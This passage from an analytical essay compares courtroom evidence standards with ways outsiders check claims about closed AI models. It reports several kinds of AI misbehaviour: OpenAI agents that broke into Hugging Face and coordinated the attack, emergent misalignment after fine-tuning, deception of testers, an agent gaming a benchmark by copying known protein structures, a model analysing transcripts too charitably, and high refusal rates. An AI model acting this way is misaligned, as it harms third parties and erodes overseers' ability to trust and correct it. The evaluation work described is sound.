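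The jury also needs to know how sure it has to be. In most civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on the criminal standard, but a simple calculation shows why it is higher. Suppose convicting an innocent person does ten times as much harm as acquitting a guilty one, a ratio the English jurist William Blackstone made famous. If p is the probability of guilt, the expected harm is 10(1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting, so convicting does less harm only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, as in most civil cases.

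Judges use the lower standard to decide what evidence to admit, even in criminal trials. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the American federal rules, traces this to a 1987 Supreme Court decision. A jury may therefore hear a DNA result that the judge considers only probably reliable.

### Daubert, Rule 702 and the draft Rule 707

For most of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted a scientific technique if experts in the field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the reasoning and methods themselves. It suggested five questions:

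- Can the technique be tested, and has anyone tested it?
- Have other experts reviewed it, and has it been published?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Do experts in the field generally accept it?

Judges can weigh these factors as the case requires, and they can admit evidence based on a technique that is not generally accepted. In 1997 the Supreme Court added that a judge may reject a conclusion if only the expert's own word connects it to the data.

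Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. A December 2023 amendment states that the judge must find each of these more likely than not. The Advisory Committee explains that many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury, as matters of how much weight to give the testimony. A party that relies on secret software must therefore persuade the judge that it works before the jury considers it.

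Rule 702 covers experts, but a witness may know nothing about a program except how to run it. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the original draft applied Rule 702's standards to any "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Justice Department considered the rule unnecessary because Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, as Williams (2026) reports in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

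In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but it did not send the new draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts in October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

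Even if the redraft never takes effect, it suggests what judges might ask about a closed model. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can get access to it, for instance through research licences. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result. But the party offering it may overcome this by showing through an expert how the system was trained and that validation studies found few errors.

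### Breath tests in New Jersey

In the Supreme Court of New Jersey case *State v. Jane H. Chun* (2008), twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine. Its maker, Draeger, had refused to hand over the source code, so the retired judge who heard the evidence had to rely on "black box" tests, which give a machine samples of known strength and check whether it reports them correctly.

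After Draeger joined the case in 2007, the court ordered an independent review of the code because people's liberty was at stake. It did so even though it found considerable merit in the argument that a machine that consistently gives correct results needs no further explanation.

The review uncovered a real error. The Alcotest normally measures two breath samples by two methods, which gives four readings. If these disagree too much, it takes a third sample, which brings the total to six. The program had room for only four, so it could lose the lowest reading and report too high an alcohol level. The court estimated that as many as 5% of drivers might ordinarily need a third sample. Black-box tests would probably have missed the error, because samples of a fixed strength seldom produce the disagreement that triggers a third sample.

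Draeger's own expert identified this error, and the company's programmer admitted causing it. The programmer also revealed an algorithm that both independent reviewers had missed. It compensated for an ageing sensor by raising one method's reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two methods. The court accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound but noted that it undercut Draeger's marketing of the two measurements as independent. Questioning the people who built the machine thus revealed at least as much as letting outsiders read the code.

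A defence expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, but the court considered most of them matters of style. It ruled the Alcotest reliable on the condition that the state recalculate every three-sample result, correct the software and calibrate the machines twice a year. In 2013 the court rejected a claim that the state had not complied with its order, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

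Reading the code could not show whether the police were using the machines properly. The Supreme Court of New Jersey recalled in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024) that a police sergeant had certified calibration checks that were done improperly, which put more than 20,000 results in doubt.

### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

The COMPAS program scores offenders from one to ten on how likely they are to commit another crime. A Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high scores when refusing him probation. The program's developer, Northpointe, treated its scoring method as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

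The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) and did not order Northpointe to disclose anything. It reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as how often the police had arrested him. But this let him check only what went into the program. If Northpointe had given one answer twice the weight it deserved, Loomis could not have found the error by checking his answers.

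The court did bar judges from using a score to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. Any report containing a score must also warn the judge that Northpointe has kept the calculation secret, that nobody has validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need regular updating. Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test, but the court didn't consider this because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

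Although nobody in the case inspected the formula, researchers elsewhere had compared COMPAS scores with what offenders went on to do. ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed data on 10,000 defendants in one Florida county. It concluded that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants, but Northpointe disputed this. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that it met the usual standard for predicting reoffending in general but not for predicting violence. Wisconsin could have run its own study, which would have been more useful than a warning, because these studies needed only scores and criminal records.

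The warnings do not specify how much less a judge should rely on a score. One judge might give the score slightly less weight and another might ignore it, and both would be following the ruling. Nobody can verify the trial judge's statement that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

### DNA software and the right to read its code

In April 2017, two gunmen fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The DNA on the guns did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so the company Cybergenetics analysed it with TrueAllele, a program that estimates how much more probable a DNA mixture is if a particular person contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. The results linked Corey Pickett to one of the guns and a ski mask.

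Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert inspect it under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million penalty for breaking the terms. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that reading the roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, and gave this as a reason the defence did not need the code.

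In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed a trial judge's refusal to let defense lawyers inspect Cybergenetics' DNA software. It held that defendants may examine the code and development records of novel DNA software if they show a particular need. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else relevant. A court order to keep the code confidential would protect Cybergenetics from competitors.

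Perlin had cited more than 30 validation studies and publications without mentioning the part that he and other Cybergenetics staff had played in them. None of the studies independently checked whether the code carried out the published method correctly. Upturn, a group that filed a brief in the case, added that the software version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than any version in those studies. Users of closed models have the same problem when a developer updates a model after publishing its test results.

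The court also relied on the history of two similar programs. According to its opinion, a review of FST, New York City's DNA software, had shown in 2017 that the program was unreliable, and analysts had found errors in STRmix that produced misleading results. STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly. In a later case, New Jersey prosecutors denied that reviewing STRmix's code had revealed catastrophic errors. The Alcotest is a better example of what code review can find, because the company's own programmer confirmed the error in court.

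Two weeks later, prosecutors asked the appeal court to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics. The court had ruled that Pickett's expert should be able to find out whether TrueAllele works, but had not decided whether it does.

### The British Post Office convictions

From 1999, the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the person in charge for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data.

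Prosecutors in England once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament abolished this requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Branch managers had little chance of producing such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

The presumption can mislead even if the computer is nearly always right. For example, if 10 of 10,000 branches have a thief, and the software detects all 10 thefts but reports a false shortfall in 0.2% of the other branches, it gives the correct result for about 99.8% of branches. But it also produces about 20 false shortfalls, so about two thirds of the people it implicates are innocent.

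In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more with an Act in 2024. That Act left the presumption in place, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

### What the American science advisers asked for

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a stricter test for forensic methods such as comparing bullets or fingerprints. It wanted studies to measure how often examiners were wrong by giving them samples whose true source the researchers knew. It asked for more than one such study, run by people with no stake in the outcome, and said that long experience and good professional practice could not replace these measurements.

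PCAST also wanted examiners to report the highest plausible error rate along with the best estimate. In one study of firearms examiners, the estimated rate of false matches was 1 in 66, but the data were consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 46. Even if a method makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

PCAST called for independent groups to check both the scientific method behind DNA software and whether the program carries it out correctly. The court in Pickett's case relied on this advice and noted that no independent group had done the second check for TrueAllele. The Justice Department had declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit, so they remain advisory.

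### When a party withholds evidence

In an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The boy sued, and the judge told the jury to draw what lawyers call an adverse inference: unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume the missing stones were of the best quality that would fit the setting.

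Courts today infer that missing evidence was unfavourable to a party only if that party controlled the evidence, it matters to the case, and there is no good explanation for its absence. If a party in an American federal case loses electronic records, the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to that party only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them.

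These conditions make sense because a refusal to disclose is informative only if honest parties are free to disclose, as with the 200 imaginary companies in the previous section. Almost every leading developer keeps its weights private, so a refusal to release them is weak evidence about any one finding. Refusing to show even a few dozen test transcripts with the dangerous details removed is more suspicious, because a developer with a sound result could usually share them with little effort or risk.

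Judges can often order access to evidence instead of guessing why a party is reluctant to share it. The court in Pickett's case ordered access to the company's code so that an expert could examine it, and did not infer from the company's reluctance that the code was faulty.

### Applying the Daubert factors to a developer's claim

Suppose a developer reports that its unreleased model deceived testers in 20 of 1,000 scenarios, then calls an expert to defend that figure in court.

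Only the developer can test the claim by running the scenarios again, because no one else has the model. The method is easier to test. If the developer published its scenarios and grading program, outsiders could calibrate them on an open-weight model they had trained to deceive at a known rate, much as black-box tests of the Alcotest used samples of known strength. Even then, the developer might have applied the method badly to its own model.

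**Peer review and publication.** Developers often publish such figures in their own reports, without outside review. Review would help find faults in the reasoning or statistics, but referees who see only the summary can't tell whether the transcripts support it. *The Lancet*'s referees did not discover that Surgisphere's data could not be verified.

**Error rate.** The 2% is how often the model deceived its testers, not how often the test was wrong. With 1,000 independent scenarios, chance leaves a range of about 1% to 3%. Grading mistakes could matter more. If the grader catches a share s of real deceptions and wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, and q is the reported rate, the true rate is (q − f)/(s − f). A grader that flags no honest answers but misses half the deceptions would produce a reported rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%. One that catches 90% of deceptions and wrongly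 flags 1.5% of honest answers would also produce 2%, but the true rate would be about 0.6%, and roughly 15 of the 20 flagged answers would be honest. The developer could estimate both error rates by having people check a random sample of transcripts, including some the grader passed.

**Standards.** Police forces that use the Alcotest have rules on how large a breath sample must be, how closely readings must agree, and how often to calibrate the machine. A developer may decide for itself what counts as deception and how many scenarios to run. The expert could strengthen this part of the case by showing that the developer set its rules before the test and followed them.

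**General acceptance.** Researchers widely use simulated scenarios to study how models behave. They agree less about whether the results predict behaviour in real use, especially when a model's outputs show it recognised the test. A judge might therefore accept the 2% figure as a description of the test results but not as a forecast of real use.

If the expert offered only the summary figure, a judge would have good grounds to exclude it, because the link between the data and the conclusion would rest on the developer's word. If the developer also supplied the transcripts, the grading program and measured grading errors, it would have a reasonable case for admission even without publishing the weights. Those materials have much the same role as the Alcotest's source code. People can look for mistakes in a grading program, but they would learn very little from reading billions of weights.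 The judge might still want an independent team to run the model, as the draft Rule 707 suggests.

The developer's motives would also affect the weight of the evidence. A jury might give the figure more weight if it hurt the developer, because courts treat statements against the speaker's own interest as more trustworthy.

### Deadlines and the power to compel

A trial has to end in a decision, and the side with the burden of proof loses if it can't present enough evidence. Prosecutors who want to use secret software therefore have a reason to persuade its maker to let the defense inspect it. An AI developer may lose nothing if readers ignore its report. Readers also can't make the developer's programmers testify under oath, whereas the New Jersey court learned of the Alcotest's hidden adjustment through such testimony.

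Readers of research, however, can consider a claim 60% likely and wait for more evidence instead of accepting or rejecting it. Judges exclude weak evidence partly because jurors may trust it too much, and the note to the draft Rule 707 suggests warning jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. A careful reader can give the developer's 2% figure a little weight without treating it as proof, so applying a court's admission rules to research would discard useful information.

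Governments deciding whether a company may release a model are in a position closer to a court's. They may have a deadline, and they cannot always demand the evidence. If wrongly approving a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe one, Blackstone's ratio applies again, and a government should want to be at least 91% sure that the model is safe. A report showing only that the model is more likely than not to be safe would fall well short.

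## How claims about closed models fared when others could test them

Outsiders have tested some claims about closed models, although they cannot order a company to let an expert examine its software, as a court can. Sometimes the developer later released the model or gave a second team access, and sometimes researchers looked for the same effect in a different model. These checks are too few and too varied to give an overall success rate, but in most of those that failed, the outsiders could not test exactly the same thing as the original researchers.

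### Scores on released products

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Most rival models solved around 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, ran its own test. o3 scored closer to 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

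Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-percentage-point gap, because the standard error of the difference would be about 4.3 points if each test had used 150 problems. But OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model, and FrontierMath contained a different number of problems by April. OpenAI had also let the model use more computing power on each answer. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The December results also included a lower score, which attracted much less attention.

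The 25% figure may therefore have been accurate for the system OpenAI ran, but outsiders could not check it because they never had access to that system. Epoch's test did correct a natural misreading of the announcement, that customers would soon have a model that could solve a quarter of the problems.

OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch, so Epoch was not a complete outsider. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. Epoch still published a figure that embarrassed OpenAI, which is a reason to trust the figure.

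Companies can also get a flattering score by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models. Users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 of these contests and worked out which companies had supplied the unnamed models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

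To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The scores of the identical copies differed only by luck, and the best score would tend to be higher with more copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect its best score to be about 22 points too high. On the site's scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests. A 22-point lead means winning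 about 53% of them, which is a small advantage but can move a model up several places.

Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on their motives, since anyone the site allowed to enter two copies could repeat it. But only Meta and the site's organisers had the private scores, so Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants but not calculate how much Meta had gained. Llama 4's open-weight release did not help, because nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could get.

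In 2026, First Proof's organisers avoided both problems in the second round by running every test themselves on public models and publishing all the results. This gave them a trustworthy score, but they did not check any figure a company had announced.

### Rerunning published studies

Academics who use a closed model as a research tool usually publish their prompts and code, so others should be able to rerun the work. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to do so for papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. They found 85 papers that ran experiments on language models, 69 of which used OpenAI's. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of the 18 were complete enough to run.

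The team repeated each of the five experiments 15 or 30 times, sometimes running only part of an experiment to save money. It counted a published figure as likely reproducible if the figure fell within the middle 95% of the new results.

| What the original study tested | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | The study reported 79.9% success from Python, but the reruns gave 45.6% to 55.3% |
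| Summarising code | No published figure matched |
| Writing search patterns from plain English | 5 of 26 figures matched |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ programs | About two thirds of the figures matched |
| Sorting the messages in computer logs | 25 of 32 figures matched |

Angermeir and colleagues concluded that none of the five studies was fully reproducible, two were partly reproducible and three were not reproducible. Five studies are weak evidence about the rest. If they were a random sample, the true rate of full reproducibility could be as high as 45%, because at that rate a sample of five would contain no fully reproducible studies about one time in twenty.

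Most of the obstacles had little to do with closed models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had material too incomplete to use. These gaps would have prevented a rerun on an open-weight model as well. Half of the papers whose materials had earned a "reusable" badge no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that OpenAI had retired some of them, which affected at least four of the 18 papers that had looked promising.

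Retired models were not the only difficulty. Ten of those 18 papers also did not specify a dated version of the model in their code. The team had to guess which version of GPT-4 the translation study had used, so the fall from 80% to about 50% may reflect a different version, an error in the original study, or an error in the rerun. Angermeir and colleagues deliberately did not ask the original authors for help, which kept the rerun independent but left the cause of the fall unresolved.

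The mismatches look more like the result of a change of model than of selective reporting. If the original papers had mostly reported lucky results, the new figures should usually be worse. In the study of code summaries, some were worse and others were better, and several of the mismatches in the log study were improvements. The large drop in the translation study could have either cause.

### Repeating an effect in other models

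Researchers who cannot test a closed model can look for a reported effect in a model they can run. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o, or train the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the accompanying text did not mention. The fine-tuned model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave people. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

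Betley and colleagues found a weaker effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported that this model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent answers a third of the time. When they replaced the insecure code in the training examples with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports, open-weight models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of the answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

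These results are strong evidence that emergent misalignment is real. It appears in models from different companies, after training on different kinds of bad examples, and anyone with a suitable computer can produce it. But the results do little to confirm the 20% figure for GPT-4o. If the correct figure had been 10%, Turner and colleagues would have got the same results from Qwen. Both groups also used GPT-4o to grade the answers, so a fault in its grading could have affected both sets of results.

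In June 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona", that they could strengthen or weaken to produce more or fewer misaligned answers. Outsiders could not look for that pattern in GPT-4o, but Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a comparable one in an open-weight Qwen model, and removing it eliminated most of the misaligned answers. That makes OpenAI's account more believable, but OpenAI could still have misidentified the pattern in its own model.

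Anthropic's work on circuit tracing has had more mixed results elsewhere. The method replaces parts of a model with a simplified imitation whose components are easier to interpret, then traces how those components influence one another as they produce an answer. Researchers check the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model. In March 2025, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, activity representing a possible final word appeared before Haiku began the second line, and suppressing that activity made the line end with a different word. Anthropic described this as planning, and acknowledged that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

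Two months later, Anthropic released tools for applying the method to open-weight models. Researchers used the tools on two small models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and found signs of multi-step reasoning like those in Haiku. But when Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the same poetry task in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), they concluded that it improvised its rhymes one word at a time rather than planning them.

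This failure does not show that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku. Gemma 2 2B is a small model, and planning may appear only in larger models or after different training. Nainani and colleagues used their own criteria for planning, which may be stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic may also have misread its results. The Gemma experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and settling the matter would require an experiment on Haiku.

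A successful replication in another model is therefore usually more informative than a failed one. Suppose there are 100 true findings and 100 false ones about large closed models, and that half of the true findings also hold in a small open-weight model, while 10 of the false ones appear to hold there by chance. Of the 60 findings that replicate, 50 are true, or 83%. Of the 140 that don't, 50 are still true, or 36%. If only a tenth of the true findings carried over to the small model, the test would be uninformative, because true and false findings would replicate equally often.

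### Teams admitted by the developer

If a developer gives a second team access, that team can study the closed model itself. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company chose the tests it ran and wrote its own report. Anyone could have tested these models through the public interface, but the companies also switched off some safeguards for each other, which ordinary customers could not have arranged.

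OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in the other's models. In a test of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, and many of the answers they did give were wrong. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI welcomed the good results for its reasoning models as external validation of its own internal findings.

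The tests were less fair as comparisons. The Claude models did well when OpenAI replayed conversations that people had devised to make models break their instructions, but those conversations targeted the weaknesses of OpenAI's own models. In another test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions. Still, each company brought its own tests and graders, so a fault in Anthropic's internal testing was unlikely to recur in OpenAI's. Neither company used the exercise to check a specific figure that the other had published.

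METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got much deeper access in 2026, but on narrower terms. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine what had happened. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms in unusual detail.

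OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's own report was accurate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

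The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their data, but they were able to check how complete it was. On their first visit, in late July, they worked with about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions, then received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators also had the agents' messages to one another, so they picked 100 at random and tried to match them to the transcripts. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could match only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. METR estimated that the full collection covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

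METR's early drafts warned that the first collection might be incomplete, but without the random sample nobody would have known that most of the activity was missing. The full collection allowed METR to report that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A team given access can check for missing records in this way whenever it has two sets of records to compare.

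The investigators also could not run the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They could study what the agents had done but could not test whether different conditions would change their behaviour. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents, to analyse them. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early graph, and it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably.

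METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let METR print only 30 verbatim in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model had been trained. METR said that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's Lucas Sato gave a similar assurance about its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 and listed the kinds of material OpenAI had cut. Readers can learn from such a list what kind of evidence they are missing, but they have to trust METR that it would not change their minds.

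METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the text and could refuse to invite METR next time. Another complained that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. A reader pointed out in reply that OpenAI had at least let the team return twice when its first access proved inadequate.

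Although METR depended on OpenAI, its findings on the seven questions it examined deserve more trust than OpenAI's word alone, because METR found a serious gap in the material it had received, got OpenAI to fill most of it, and published the limits of its own work. The findings add very little about what happened before and after the chosen dates. OpenAI's own 37-page report covers the whole incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR did not see it before publication.

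The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before their release. Developers supply the models, and the institute decides what to test. To study misalignment, it built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, which it describes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In one study, it used the simulation to test four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, for attempts to sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. The institute's independence has two limits here. It built the simulation on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, so a fault in Petri could affect both Anthropic's results and the institute's. And where the institute's reports omit model names, readers cannot compare its results with the developers' own.

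Admitting more than one team would not necessarily solve these problems. If a developer let two rival teams study a model in the same secure enclave, they would share almost everything except their methods. The rival detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, by contrast, record different collisions.

| What may be wrong | Two teams in one enclave | A team with its own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
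| Mistakes in a team's code or statistics | Each team can catch the other's | Other teams can catch them |
| A badly designed test | They can notice, if they design separate tests | It can design its own |
| The software that runs the model or records its internal activity | Both inherit the fault | It can use different software |
| The wrong version of the model | Both study the wrong version | It does too, unless it can verify the copy |
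| Records that the developer selected | Both get the same selection | It does too for past events, but it can run new tests |
| The developer's control over publication | Both may have to leave out the same results | It depends on the contract |

For example, if a fault in the enclave's software hid part of the model's internal activity, both teams might conclude that a pattern was absent. Readers would see two independent groups agreeing and have no sign of the fault. The teams could guard against this by first calibrating the software on a known behaviour. A developer could also publish a fingerprint (a short code computed from the weights file) for each model it releases, so admitted teams could confirm which version they had.

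### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Outsiders who cannot get a closed tool may be able to build their own version from its published description, as rivals did with AlphaFold 3. That took teams of specialists months, but AI agents have begun to greatly reduce that work. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the non-profit SecureBio, tested whether AI agents could rebuild three AI tools for biology and chemistry. Its aim was to find out whether a developer can keep a dangerous or valuable tool out of other people's hands by withholding the code, but the results also bear on whether outsiders can check such a tool.

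Each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. It had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. Four AI models made three attempts in each condition, or 72 in all. Each attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one main measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

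| Tool | Average score with the full paper | Original code run for 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A closed tool that designs molecules | 99.2% to 100.7% | Not available |
| ProteinMPNN, which finds protein sequences to fit a given shape | 76.7% to 109.5% | 89% |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs new protein structures | 0% to 22.8% for three AI models, and 99.6% for one that cheated | 0% |

The near-perfect scores for the closed tool establish less than they seem to. The measure was the share of the tool's molecules that were chemically valid. Agents that saw only the abstract scored about one percentage point higher on average than those with the full paper, so reaching the published score did not require the published method. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also could not run the original tool, so they compared the rebuilt versions with the figure its developers had published. If that figure was wrong,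 the comparison was wrong too. Readers can't look up that figure because the study, for commercial reasons, does not name the tool.

The result shows that the published score is achievable, but not that the original tool achieves it.

The RFdiffusion3 results show how a good score can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original tool's score almost exactly, but its tool returned structures from a list of known ones instead of designing proteins, and 86% to 98% of its outputs were near-copies of entries in a public database. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt without copying, but its structures almost entirely lacked beta sheets, a common structural element that appeared in 98 of 100 structures from the original. The researchers found both problems by examining the structures, so someone who saw only the scores for a closed tool would have missed them.

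The agents' failures on RFdiffusion3 are not evidence against its developers either. The developers' own code, run unchanged for the same 12 hours, scored zero, because the original training had used far more computing power. If RFdiffusion3 had been closed, nobody could have run that comparison, and a sceptic might have taken the agents' failures as a sign that the paper was wrong.

An agent may also have memorized the tool it is asked to rebuild. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had another AI model search the transcripts for details that the agents had not been given. It flagged 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, whose code has been public for years, and 3 of the 24 at the closed tool. An agent that has memorized the original code may copy its mistakes, so a rebuilt version is a more independent check when the original is closed.

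Agents seem to do better when they have more of a paper's materials. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent reproduce the computational claims in four papers, with 12 runs in total. The agent matched all 158 results it set out to match, according to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*. But the agent itself divided each paper into results to check, and it divided the same paper differently from one run to the next. The perfect score would be more impressive if somebody else had drawn up the list of results.

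Closed language models are much harder to rebuild, because training the largest ones takes vast computing power and data that developers do not publish. Even a perfect rebuild would be a different model, so researchers could use it to test a claim about a training method but not one about how often the original deceives its users.

### Which claims get tested

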